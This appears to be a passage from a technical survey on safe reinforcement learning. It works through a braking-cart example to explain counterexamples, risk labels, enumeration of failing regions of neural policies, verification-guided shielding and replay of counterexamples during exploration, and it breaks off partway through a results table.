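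A simpler method is to go back a fixed number of steps from the crash, as König and colleagues do before retraining a policy. In the cart's trace, one or two steps back is too few, because the agent would start in a state from which it cannot avoid crashing. Going back three steps leads to (8, 4).

It is harder to find the step at fault when the learner is told only whether a whole run was acceptable. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network on runs that a person or a monitor has accepted or rejected. The network assigns each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors estimates the probability that the run has not yet violated the requirement. Steps that are common in accepted runs keep factors near 1, while a factor far below 1 marks a step that may have caused a violation. On 12 simulated control tasks, the agents learned to satisfy requirements that were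 never stated to them. For the cart, such a network could learn that coasting at (12, 4) is harmless, because some successful runs include it. But coasting at (8, 4), braking at (4, 4) and braking at (1, 3) occur only in runs that crash, so labels on whole runs cannot show which of them caused the crash.

### Labels on states and labels on actions

Since the fault is an action taken in a particular state, the most useful label belongs to the pair of state and action. Here is where each action leads from the four states before the crash:

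| State | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | (9, 3), recoverable | (8, 4), recoverable | (7, 5), unrecoverable |
| (8, 4) | (5, 3), recoverable | (4, 4), unrecoverable | (3, 5), unrecoverable |
| (4, 4) | (1, 3), unrecoverable | (0, 4), unrecoverable | crash |
| (1, 3) | crash | crash | crash |

A label on the state (8, 4) doesn't distinguish braking from coasting. If the label is "unsafe", the agent loses a usable state, and if it is "safe", the agent gets no warning against coasting there. Labels on (4, 4) and (1, 3) are correct, but they don't help an agent already in those states, because all its actions have the same result.

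*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) defines the critical set as all pairs of a recoverable state and an action that leads from it to an unrecoverable state. In the table, this set has three members: accelerating at (12, 4), coasting at (8, 4) and accelerating at (8, 4). An agent that starts in a recoverable state and never takes an action from the critical set never crashes. The trace revealed only one of the three, and the other two came from checking actions that the policy did not take. *SafeAdapt* (2026) similarly defines a safe policy as one that picks a safe action in every state where at least one action is unsafe.

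If the agent has an exact model of the cart, a list of unrecoverable states is enough, because the agent can compute that coasting at (8, 4) leads to (4, 4). Without a model, it cannot predict this and needs a label on the state-action pair. A Q-table is a natural place to store the label because it already has one entry for each state and action.

### Labels that expire

Now let the agent learn to brake from 8 metres on. Under this 8-metre policy, the same start leads to a safe stop:

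(12, 4) → (8, 4) → (5, 3) → (3, 2) → (2, 1) → (2, 0)

The labels on (12, 4) and (8, 4) as unsafe under the policy no longer hold. Those on (4, 4) and (1, 3) still do, and further learning will not change them because they depend only on the cart and the track, but better brakes would. If braking reduced the speed by 2 per step, the cart could stop from (4, 4) after travelling 2 metres.

Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, build this dependence on the policy into their definition of a counterexample, which is a start state from which the current policy reaches a violation. They measure it with the function

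V_π(s) = min over t from 0 to T of c(sₜ)

where T is the horizon and c is a score that is at least 0 exactly in the states without a violation. For the cart, c can be the distance d. If the run ends at a crash, V_π(12, 4) is −1 under the 5-metre policy and 2 under the 8-metre policy.

A learner should keep expired labels. The repair procedure of Boetius and Leue keeps every counterexample it has found and checks after each update whether the policy still fails on any of them. They warn that their safety critic, a network that learns to predict V_π, could otherwise forget the failures of earlier policies. The policy might then return to its original settings, and the procedure would repeat the same repairs. In the cart example, a learner that has deleted (12, 4) from its list has no record that braking from 5 metres failed, and could return to that policy because it gets to the wall faster.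 Boetius and Leue had not yet tested the procedure in experiments. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) gives some evidence for renewing the estimates, since its agents had fewer failures when the safety critic and the policy trained together than when the critic stayed fixed.

Treating an expired label as permanent can severely restrict a learner. Under the 5-metre policy, a cart at speed 4 crashes from every distance. It moves 4 metres at a time, so it starts braking 2, 3, 4 or 5 metres from the wall, but it needs 6 metres to stop. A learner that permanently avoided all these states would never travel at speed 4 again, even 100 metres from the wall. At this speed, permanent avoidance is justified only for the unrecoverable distances, 0 to 5 metres.

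One way to avoid this mistake is to judge states by the safest available policy instead of the current one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, compare a weak policy to a learner driver who has gone off a narrow road several times and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous. They train a separate recovery policy only to avoid violations, and their safety critic estimates risk under that policy. They prove that, with the best possible recovery policy, this rule permits every policy that the usual rule permits, and possibly more, because the best recovery policy never carries more risk than the policy that is still learning the task.

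A mediocre recovery policy loses part of this advantage. Hans and colleagues tried a recovery policy for the turbine learned from just 324 recorded transitions. Exploration caused no damage, but the system ruled out actions earlier than necessary, and the agent explored a smaller area than with a controller designed in advance.

### Degrees of risk

Suppose now that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged. The cart could then crash from any state in which it is moving, because the brakes might fail at every step. Whether a state counts as unrecoverable now depends on the definition. Hans and colleagues call a state supercritical if no policy can guarantee safety from it, so every moving state is supercritical. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* requires that every policy fail with probability 1, which is still true of (4, 4) and (1, 3)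 but not of (8, 4).

Three probabilities replace the yes-or-no labels. The equation for p(s) in the previous section takes the maximum over actions and gives the greatest risk, p_max(s). Taking the minimum instead gives the least risk, p_min(s), with the value 0 wherever some policy is certain to avoid a violation. Using the action that π picks gives p_π(s), the risk under that policy. For every policy,

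p_min(s) ≤ p_π(s) ≤ p_max(s)

The least risk at (8, 4) comes from braking. With probability 0.9 the brakes work and the cart reaches (5, 3), where the least risk is 0.118. With probability 0.1 they fail and it reaches (4, 4), where a crash is certain. The total is 0.9 × 0.118 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.206. The same calculation for the other states gives these risks:

| State | Least risk | 8-metre policy | 5-metre policy | Greatest risk |
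|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4) | 0.024 | 0.206 | 1 | 1 |
| (8, 4) | 0.206 | 0.206 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 4) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The greatest risk under any policy, p_max, is 1 everywhere in this example. It would be 1 even for a cart standing still 100 metres from the wall, because some policy accelerates into the wall. A counterexample to a limit on p_max therefore shows only that a dangerous policy exists, which is no reason to avoid the states in the counterexample. A high p_min is a reason to avoid a state, because no policy has a lower risk from there.

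Even then, a strict ban on a state may be impossible. Suppose the limit on the risk from (12, 4) is 0.1. An agent that brakes at once has a risk of 0.024 and meets the limit, although it still lands in (8, 4) one time in ten, when the brakes fail. An agent that coasts lands there every time and exceeds the limit. Whether the agent meets the limit depends on how often it enters (8, 4), which a label on the state alone cannot express. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) defines safe actions as those that leave p_min unchanged, which at (12, 4) means braking. It also shows that, under a limit on total risk, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the agent did earlier, even in the same state.

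Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, likewise treat safety as a matter of degree when outcomes are random, and rate each action by the lowest risk achievable after taking it. Eisele and colleagues use two thresholds to turn these degrees into a yes-or-no label, counting a state as viable if some policy avoids failure for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. They limit the claim to T steps because the noise in their model is unbounded, which rules out a guarantee for all time.

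### Why "safe" needs a proof

A crash is enough to prove that a state is unsafe under a policy in a world without chance. A success proves much less. The 8-metre policy stops the cart from (12, 4), but if the cart starts one metre farther away, it crashes:

(13, 4) → (9, 4) → (5, 4) → (2, 3) → (0, 2) → (−1, 1)

The policy coasts at 9 metres and can next act at 5 metres, 1 metre short of the 6 metres it needs. A tester who saw only the run from (12, 4) might well assume that more room makes the cart safer.

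A run can also look successful because it is too short. At speed 4, some policy avoids a crash for one step if the distance is at least 3 metres, for two steps if it is at least 5, and for three or more steps if it is at least 6. A two-step check would pass (5, 4), which is unrecoverable. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the fact that the set of states from which the agent can stay safe for k steps shrinks as k grows, towards the set from which it can stay safe forever. For speeds up to 4, this set stops shrinking after three steps. Thomas and colleagues assume more generally that a violation always follows within a fixed number of steps once the agent enters an unrecoverable state. If this holds and the engineer knows that number, checking that many steps shows whether a state is recoverable. On the slippery track, a successful run is even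 weaker evidence, because an agent that brakes from (8, 4) stops in time in about four runs out of five.

The successful run from (12, 4) does become a proof for the states it passes through once one fact is added: on the track with reliable brakes, a cart standing at (2, 0) can stay there for ever. A proof for all states needs a more general argument. Suppose d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, the cart is moving and the agent brakes. The new speed is v − 1, and the new distance is

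d − (v − 1) ≥ v(v − 1)/2 − (v − 1) = (v − 1)(v − 2)/2

This is the same condition for the new speed, so it holds after every further step. As long as it holds, d cannot be below 0, so a policy that always brakes is safe from every state that meets the condition. Few real systems have such a simple formula, and a later section describes how researchers train a network to replace it.

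## From single counterexamples to maps of safe and unsafe regions

The cart's states are pairs of whole numbers, so a learner can list the failing ones and recognise them when the agent returns to them. Most neural policies read continuous measurements instead, and an agent will almost never get exactly the same reading twice. A label on one failing point is therefore of little use unless it also applies to nearby points, and a single counterexample does not show how far the label should extend.

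The braking network must brake at every distance from 0 to 5 metres but coasts from 4 metres on, so it fails between 4 and 5 metres. If the verifier returns the counterexample d = 4.5 and the learner marks everything within 0.1 metres of it as failing, the learner misses four fifths of the failing distances. If it marks everything within 1 metre, it catches them all but also marks the distances from 3.5 to 4 metres, where the network brakes correctly. The learner could instead mark a small neighbourhood, query the verifier for another counterexample outside it and repeat, but the number of neighbourhoods needed to fill a region grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

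A single counterexample also reveals little about how widespread the failures are. A verifier gives the same verdict whether a network fails in a tiny part of its domain or across much of it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of failing inputs for a network from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding other aircraft. It estimates that between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of the inputs in the tested domain violate the requirement. With inputs rounded to three decimals, that is at least 23,547 failing inputs, of which an ordinary verifier returns one.

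### Counting and locating every failure

The full answer to a check of single decisions is the set of all failing inputs:

Γ = { x in X : f(x) is in Y }

X is the input domain, f is the network and Y is the set of outputs that break the requirement. Γ is the set of inputs in X for which f gives an output in Y. The violation rate is the size of Γ divided by the size of X. For the braking network, Γ is the range from 4 to 5 metres, and the violation rate is 20 per cent.

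Marzari and colleagues compute Γ by asking a complete verifier two questions about each region: whether it contains a failing input, and whether it contains a passing one. If the answer to either question is no, the whole region gets one label. If both answers are yes, the algorithm cuts the region in half and asks again. On the braking network, the first four cuts give this result:

| Distances (metres) | Contains a failure? | Contains a pass? | Result |
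|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | no | yes | safe |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | no | yes | safe |
| 4.375 to 5 | yes | no | failing |
| 4.0625 to 4.375 | yes | no | failing |
| 3.75 to 4.0625 | yes | yes | cut again |

At this stage the violation rate must lie between 18.75 and 25 per cent. Further cuts narrow the gap but never close it, because repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 5 never puts a boundary exactly at 4. The algorithm therefore needs a minimum resolution at which it stops, such as the number of decimals the computer stores.

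Finding one counterexample is NP-complete. Counting all of them is harder, and Marzari and colleagues proved that it is #P-complete. The class #P covers counting the solutions to a problem, while NP covers deciding whether one exists. Their proof builds on the earlier hardness proof for verification, which translates a logical formula into a network. Each assignment that satisfies the formula corresponds to exactly one failing input, so counting the failing inputs also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a standard #P-complete problem. Listing all the failing regions is at least as hard, since the list also gives the count.

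In experiments, the exact method took between 196 and 234 minutes on networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs. It had not finished after 24 hours on networks of the same depth and width with five inputs.

Marzari and colleagues also offer a faster method, CountingProVe, which estimates the violation rate without mapping the failures. It splits the domain so that about half of the sampled failures fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats until the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then scales that count up to the whole domain and lowers it slightly, by a factor of 2^−0.02. A single estimate can be too high with a probability of up to 0.986, so the method uses the lowest of 350 independent estimates as a lower limit on the rate. The chance that all 350 are too high is at most 0.986³⁵⁰, or about 0.8 per cent. Counting the passing inputs in the same way gives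 an upper limit. For one of the two-input networks, the interval ran from 19.7 to 22.6 per cent, and the exact rate was 20.78 per cent. This is enough to rank policies by safety, but a learner that has to avoid or repair the failures also needs their locations.

### How ε-ProVe draws the map

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, replaced the two verifier calls per region with random sampling. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, first reduces the requirement to a single number that is negative exactly when the network fails. For the braking network, this could be the brake score minus the coast score. The algorithm then works through a list of regions, which at first contains only the whole domain:

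1. Take a region from the list, draw 3,500 random inputs from it and run the network on each.
2. If none of the results is negative, label the region safe.
3. If all of them are negative, label the region unsafe.
4. If there are some of each, cut the region in two and put both parts on the list.
5. Stop when the list is empty or the remaining regions have reached the smallest permitted size, and leave those out of the safe set.

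On the braking network, about 700 of the first 3,500 samples fail, so the algorithm splits the range and continues much as in the table above. After 18 halvings, the undecided piece around 4 metres is 0.02 millimetres wide.

The lowest and highest sampled results understate the range of outputs that the network can produce. Interval arithmetic overstates that range, so it can prove a region safe, which sampling cannot do. Sampling can still bound, with high confidence, how much of a region fails. If more than 0.5 per cent of a region's volume fails, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all pass is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Even for a map of 10,000 regions, the chance of labelling any region safe when more than 0.5 per cent of it fails is below one in 4,000. Marzari and colleagues state the guarantee as 99.9 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of each safe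 region is safe.

The remaining half a per cent can contain failures. Suppose a network brakes correctly everywhere between 0 and 5 metres except in a band one millimetre wide. The band is 0.02 per cent of the range, and 3,500 samples miss it about half the time. When they do, ε-ProVe labels the whole range safe at the first step, which is consistent with its guarantee. A complete verifier would find the band. When Marzari and colleagues checked all 252 safe regions of one small network with an exact method, they found failures in two, covering 0.031 and 0.049 per cent of those regions.

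The maps were quick to compute and nearly complete. For the network on which the exact count took 234 minutes, ε-ProVe needed 0.4 seconds and returned 335 safe regions covering 78.5 per cent of the domain, compared with a true safe share of 79.1 per cent. Across all benchmarks, it fell short of the reference value by 1.27 per cent on average. The largest shortfall, 5.33 per cent, was on a navigation network with 22 inputs.

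The guaranteed coverage is much lower than these measurements. Under certain conditions, if the true safe set consists of boxes at least k grid steps wide in each of d inputs, the algorithm finds at least a fraction ((k − 2)/k)^d of it. For boxes ten steps wide, this bound is 64 per cent with two inputs but only 17 per cent with eight.

The choice of cuts strongly affects how many regions the map contains. On one ACAS Xu network, cutting where the passing and failing samples separate best gave 2,462 safe regions in 27 seconds. Cutting along a randomly chosen input gave more than 22,000 and took over four minutes.

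### What the labels on a map mean

These maps describe single decisions, so an "unsafe" label applies only to the current policy's choice and is no longer valid once the policy changes. Whether a map protects the agent over a whole run depends on which actions the requirement forbids. For the cart at speed 4, if the requirement forbids only actions that cause a crash in the next step, the map of the 5-metre policy marks distances from 0 to 2 metres, where no action can prevent a crash. If the requirement also forbids avoidable moves into unrecoverable states, the agent must brake at distances from 6 to 9 metres. The map of the 5-metre policy then marks all four of these distances, while the map of the 8-metre policy marks only 9 metres, the distance from which that policy crashed in the earlier example. The engineer had to know the stopping-distance formula to write this second requirement.

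If the map marks a safe input as unsafe, the agent takes an unnecessary precaution, but if it marks a failing input as safe, nothing protects the agent there. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, therefore accept only the first kind of error. An engineer can draw unsafe regions generously, add undecided pieces to them and merge them into simpler shapes without losing soundness, because only the safe regions need proof.

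### Verification-guided shielding

Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) built a system on this principle in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A shield checks the policy's actions while the agent runs and replaces the unsafe ones. Checking every action is slow, so the system uses a map of the policy's failures to switch the shield on only where it might be needed.

Their main test environment is Particle World, in which an agent crosses a two-dimensional arena to reach a target without hitting walls or obstacles. The policy is a network with 32 ReLUs and eight inputs: four distance readings (left, right, up and down), the agent's position and the target's position. The network has one output for each direction, and the agent moves in the direction with the highest output. The step length is that output times 0.055. The requirement is that no step be longer than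 the distance to the obstacle in that direction. For example, if the highest output is 0.8 for "up", the agent moves up by 0.044. This violates the requirement if the upward distance reading is 0.03. The agent has no momentum to carry it into a wall on later steps, so a requirement on single decisions is enough to prevent collisions here.

Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents and selected the five that performed best, which reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of runs. They recorded no collisions in 100 random trials. But the verifier found a counterexample for each of the five, and none of the hundreds of trained networks they analysed was safe over the whole input domain. In a separate measurement without a shield, the five policies did collide, at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these are shares of runs, 100 trials would often show no collision.

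The method has five steps:

1. **Splitting.** ε-ProVe divides the input domain into regions that it labels safe or unsafe. This took between four and just over eight minutes per policy.
2. **Formal checking.** Marabou, a complete verifier, checks every region that ε-ProVe labelled safe. If it finds a counterexample, the whole region becomes unsafe. The regions already labelled unsafe need no check, because sampling has found failures in them.
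3. **Clustering.** An algorithm merges neighbouring unsafe regions into larger ones, because Particle World produced about 60,000 of them on average and searching such a long list at every step would be slow.
4. **Symbolic representation.** A solver rewrites the merged regions as a shorter logical formula.
5. **Shielding.** While the agent runs, a program looks up whether the current input lies in an unsafe region. If it does, the shield checks the action. Otherwise the policy acts alone.

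The second step turns a statistical statement into a proof. In the example with the one-millimetre band, ε-ProVe may label the range safe, but Marabou would find the band, and the range would be relabelled unsafe. This step took 1.44 to 2.26 hours per policy, about two hours on average, on a cluster with 160 processors, with a three-hour limit on each query. The published pseudocode relabels a region only when the verifier finds a counterexample, but a region on which the verifier times out would also have to be labelled unsafe, since it has not been proved safe.

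Clustering can merge nearby unsafe regions because an unsafe region is allowed to be larger than necessary. If a policy fails between 4 and 4.3 metres and again between 4.4 and 5, the merged region runs from 4 to 5 metres. It contains every failing input, plus a safe gap of 0.1 metres in which the shield will run unnecessarily. Merging safe regions in the same way could label a failing input as safe.

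The table compares the five Particle World policies. Overhead is the computing time relative to running the policy without a shield.

| Policy | Collisions without shield | Actions the full shield replaced | Time the shield was active with the map | Overhead, shield always on | Overhead with the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33% | 9.6% | 28.6% | 40.0× | 14.1× |
| 66 | 0.21% | 5.6% | 32.4% | 32.5× | 13.1× |
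| 239 | 0.27% | 5.3% | 44.5% | 36.3× | 21.5× |
| 251 | 0.41% | 11.0% | 37.6% | 31.1× | 13.2× |
| 258 | 0.62% | 10.9% | 33.8% | 35.5× | 13.9× |

The full shield prevented every collision. With the map, the shield ran in roughly a third of the steps, which cut the overhead by 41 to 65 per cent, but it was still active far more often than needed. For policy 239, the full shield replaced 5.3 per cent of actions, while the map switched the shield on 44.5 per cent of the time. This excess comes partly from clustering and partly from regions where some inputs fail and others pass. The logical formula from the fourth step was slightly slower to search than the list of regions, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of these measurements.

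In the other environment, Mapless Navigation, a robot steers by seven laser readings and can drive and turn at the same time. A shield that was always on multiplied the computing time by 4.4 to 4.8, and with the map this fell to between 1.5 and 3.6. With the map, the shield was active from 1.3 per cent of the time for one policy to 61.7 per cent for another. The policy at 1.3 per cent still took 1.6 times as long to run as it did without a shield. Running the shield so rarely should add only about 5 per cent to the computing time, so most of the remaining increase presumably comes from searching the map.

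To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal check for Mapless Navigation. Its safe regions therefore have only ε-ProVe's probabilistic guarantee, and each may contain a small share of inputs on which the policy fails without the shield. Even a complete formal check would not rule out every collision there, because the requirements cover only what the sensors measure, and an obstacle can stand undetected between two laser beams.

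### Smaller maps and better use of them

Sixty thousand regions are awkward for any later step, and ε-ProVe tends to produce many small ones because all its cuts belong to a single tree. RF-ProVe, which Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) present in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, uses a collection of shallow trees instead. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains many decision trees on different random selections of these examples. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes where every example has the chosen output, such as a particular action. A box may look uniform only because it contains few examples, so RF-ProVe draws up to 1,379 new inputs from each sparsely filled box and discards the box if any of them has a different output.

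Marzari and colleagues compared RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and with the method that Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2024) describe in *PREMAP*, which uses linear bounds instead of sampling and therefore returns regions with no wrong inputs. The hardest benchmark was Dubinsrejoin, an aerospace control task, with a target coverage of 90 per cent:

| Method | Regions | Share of the wanted set covered | Wrong inputs in the map | Time |
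|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Without the extra samples, the share of wrong inputs on this task rose to 3.4 per cent. RF-ProVe is not always the fastest method. On Lunarlander, a simulated landing task, it took 59 seconds and ε-ProVe took 12, but it described the set with 42 regions, compared with 440 for ε-ProVe.

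The best map depends on its use. If an engineer uses RF-ProVe to map 90 per cent of the failing inputs, the map shows where the agent needs more training. Using it to decide when to turn on a shield would be dangerous, because the shield would stay off for the tenth of failing inputs that the map misses. For a shield, the engineer should map the safe inputs instead. The shield would then run unnecessarily on the safe inputs that the map misses, but the 0.3 per cent of wrongly included inputs would be failures labelled safe, and a formal check like the one in verification-guided shielding has to remove them. PREMAP's regions would not need that check, but they cover less, so the shield would be on more often. PREMAP can also compute an over-approximation of the failing inputs, which a shield could use directly.

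The volume a map certifies is an imperfect measure of its value, because an agent doesn't visit all inputs equally often. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports tests of verification-guided shielding on robot policies, with no violations and few replaced actions. An indoor navigation policy had a smaller certified volume than an outdoor one, yet the shield replaced fewer of its actions. The number of replacements depends on how often the policy enters the uncertified part and how often it proposes an unsafe action there. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution and always splits the undecided regions with the highest probability. The total probability of the safe regions is a lower limit on the chance that the network behaves safely, and 1 minus the total probability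 of the unsafe regions is an upper limit.

An engineer can also map only the areas around states where the agent has already failed. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues record the states in which a navigation policy collides during training. After training, they enumerate the unsafe regions in a neighbourhood around each of these states. They remove those regions from the set in which the agent may move, and use a control barrier function to keep the agent inside the remaining set. This function is positive inside the permitted set and zero on its edge. At each step, a small optimisation changes the policy's speeds as little as possible while preventing the function from becoming negative. A later section covers how researchers train such functions, including with enumerated regions instead of single attack points, as in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*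 (2026).

Across 100 simulated runs, the correction eliminated collisions for a wheeled robot and an aquatic drone and raised their success rates. Some of the enumerated regions contained no visible obstacle but were places where the policy had learned to stand almost still, and the correction helped the agent move on. On a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, the collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero and the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent. These are averages over only ten runs, too few to reveal rare collisions. The map also has no regions for failures that did not occur during training, and the correction can only react to obstacles that the robot's sensors detect.

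## Practising on counterexamples between rounds of exploration

Most of the maps described so far cover trained policies. Ji and Filieri designed their method for an agent that is still exploring an unfamiliar environment, when there is no finished policy to map and no model of the environment for a verifier to check. A program builds a rough model from the agent's own runs, a solver extracts counterexamples from the model, and the agent practises inside them before it returns to the real environment. The agent therefore does part of its trial and error where a collision harms nothing.

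The safety requirement, P≤λ[F unsafe], is that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most λ. A state counts as unsafe only if entering it is itself a violation. Episodes end as soon as the agent enters such a state, so the violation rate is the share of episodes that end this way. The agent recognises an unsafe state when it arrives there, but has to learn which earlier actions to avoid.

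### One round of the method

Ji and Filieri alternate exploration and practice:

1. The agent explores the real environment with ordinary Q-learning or, where states are continuous, with a deep Q-network (DQN), which stores the values in a neural network instead of a table. A program records every run.
2. After each episode, a statistical test updates its estimate of the violation rate. If the rate probably exceeds λ, the program interrupts exploration.
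3. The program encloses all the unsafe states visited so far in boxes and estimates a small abstract model from the recorded runs.
4. A solver finds several counterexamples in this model. Each is a small sub-model that carries a risk above λ by itself.
5. The agent replays recorded transitions inside each sub-model, receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state, and updates its Q-values.
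6. The agent resumes exploration with the new values, and the test starts afresh because the agent now behaves differently.

Practising on counterexamples lowers an action's value, so the agent chooses it less often, but the method never forbids the action and the agent can still pick it at random. If the designer already has some recorded runs or a partial model, the first round can start from those.

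The test in step 2 uses a Beta distribution to represent uncertainty about the true violation rate. After each episode, it compares the chance that this rate is above λ with the chance that it is below. Exploration stops when the odds exceed a threshold, which Ji and Filieri call the Bayes factor and set to 1 in their main experiments. They also require at least 50 samples before the test can stop exploration.

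Suppose λ = 0.2 and the test starts by treating every violation rate as equally likely. If 9 of the first 50 episodes end in a violation, the odds that the rate is above 0.2 are about 0.7 to 1, and exploration continues. If 10 do, the odds are 1.25 to 1, and practice begins. If the odds had to reach 10 instead of 1, the agent would need 14 violations. In this example, the agent therefore experiences at least ten real violations before it first practises.

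### Boxes around the visited hazards

The program draws the boxes by solving a version of the red-blue set cover problem. The red points are the unsafe states that the agent has visited, and the blue points are the safe ones. The program looks for the smallest number of boxes that contain every red point and at most a fraction f of the blue points. Ji and Filieri set f to 0.05 in three of their environments and 0.15 in the fourth.

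For example, a robot on a straight track may have found positions 2.1, 2.4, 2.9 and 6.0 unsafe. It has also visited 20 safe positions, one of them at 2.6 and six between 2.9 and 6.0. A single box from 2.1 to 6.0 would contain seven safe positions, or 35 per cent, which is more than f = 0.05 permits. Two boxes, one from 2.1 to 2.9 and a tiny one around 6.0, contain only the safe position at 2.6, or 5 per cent, which is within the limit. With f = 0, the program would need three boxes.

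The box from 2.1 to 2.9 also labels position 2.7 unsafe, although the robot has never been there, so a few failures can label a whole region. The unsafe boxes may include safe states, but they never leave out an unsafe state that the agent has visited. If the agent later finds a hazard in a box that counts as safe, the program splits that box. A minimum side length, 1 in the grid worlds and 0.01 in the continuous environments, keeps the boxes from shrinking indefinitely.

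Each box becomes one state of the abstract model, and the program estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded runs. If the agent moved right from a certain box 40 times and landed in an unsafe box 10 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. Early estimates rest on few visits, so one unlucky slip can make an action look very risky. To keep the model small, the program then merges neighbouring boxes that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities. Boxes far from any hazard tend to merge, so the model is most detailed near hazards, where small differences decide the outcome.

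### Replaying recorded failures

A practice run begins at the start state. For each of its abstract states, the counterexample gives one action and the probabilities of the next abstract state. The program draws the next abstract state at random using these probabilities, then searches the records for a real transition between the two abstract states with that action. Every step therefore happened in the real environment, although the steps may come from different episodes. The run ends with a penalty when it reaches an unsafe state. If no recorded transition fits the next step, the program discards the run.

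The cart from the earlier section shows how the penalty changes the agent's choices. Recall that the cart crashed after coasting from (12, 4) to (8, 4) and again to (4, 4), then braking too late. Suppose each cart state is its own abstract state and every table entry starts at 0. A crash brings a penalty of −1, other moves earn nothing, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first replay of the crash after braking at (1, 3) gives

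Q((1, 3), brake) ← 0 + 0.5 [ −1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 ] = −0.5

and a second replay lowers the entry to −0.75. The action one step earlier was to brake at (4, 4), which led to (1, 3). Its update uses the highest entry at (1, 3). Coasting and accelerating there still have the value 0, so the highest entry is 0 and nothing changes at (4, 4). The penalty moves back only when every action at (1, 3) has a negative value.

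One counterexample cannot achieve this, because it contains only one action for each state. The solver has to find others with the help of blocking clauses. Suppose practice has lowered all three entries at (1, 3) to −0.75. The next replay of braking at (4, 4) then gives

Q((4, 4), brake) ← 0 + 0.5 [ 0 + 0.9 × (−0.75) − 0 ] ≈ −0.34

Coasting at (4, 4) falls to the same value through the state (0, 4), and accelerating there crashes at once, so its entry drops to −0.5 or lower. The highest entry at (4, 4) is now −0.34, and the penalty reaches the decision that caused the crash:

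Q((8, 4), coast) ← 0 + 0.5 [ 0 + 0.9 × (−0.34) − 0 ] ≈ −0.15

Braking at (8, 4) leads to a state from which the cart can stop, and the entry for braking is still 0, so the agent now prefers to brake there. The updates penalise only the decision at fault, and not the harmless decision to coast at (12, 4) before it. This is because the value of coasting at (12, 4) depends on the best action at (8, 4), which has the value 0.

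The agent needs real crashes to reach this precision, because it can replay only what it has experienced. The cart must crash in three ways from (1, 3), in three ways from (0, 4) and once from (4, 4) before the entry for coasting at (8, 4) becomes negative. A neural network would probably need fewer crashes, since an update for one state also shifts the values of similar states, but this could also lower the values of safe actions.

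Practice also shows the agent failures more often than they really occur. A sub-model keeps the transitions that lead to failure and can drop the others, so every completed practice run ends in a violation. For example, suppose an action reaches the goal, worth 1, with probability 0.7 and crashes with probability 0.3. If a crash earns nothing during exploration, the action's value is 0.7. With a penalty of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5, a single replay of the crash lowers that value to 0.7 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.7) = −0.15, which is below the value of standing still. Later exploration raises the value again, but Ji and Filieri warn that practising too often can make the agent so cautious that it stays in known safe areas and never learns the task.

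### Results in four environments

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four simulated environments in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. In DiscreteGrid, it must reach two goals in order while avoiding unsafe cells, and 15 per cent of its moves go in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout but continuous positions, and the length of each move varies around 2. FrozenLake8x8 is a standard test on an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. MarsRover uses a map of part of Melas Chasma, a canyon on Mars, where boxes cannot match the outlines of the unsafe areas exactly.

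The experiments compared the method with plain Q-learning in the two grid worlds and with plain DQN in the two continuous environments. The grid-world experiments also included QL-LCRL, an earlier method that adjusts the reward during learning to favour behaviour that satisfies a logical formula. The continuous experiments omitted QL-LCRL because its continuous version learns from randomly sampled data instead of exploring.

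Each cell in the table gives the safety rate first and the reward second, averaged over ten runs. The target is 1 − λ, the lowest safety rate that meets the requirement.

| Environment | Target safety | Q-learning or DQN | QL-LCRL | Practice on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.80 | 0.299 / 0.924 | 0.387 / 0.99 | 0.572 / 0.99 |
| FrozenLake8x8 | 0.65 | 0.339 / 0.55 | 0.401 / 0.54 | 0.443 / 0.59 |
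| HybridGrid | 0.80 | 0.548 / 0.753 | not tested | 0.687 / 0.78 |
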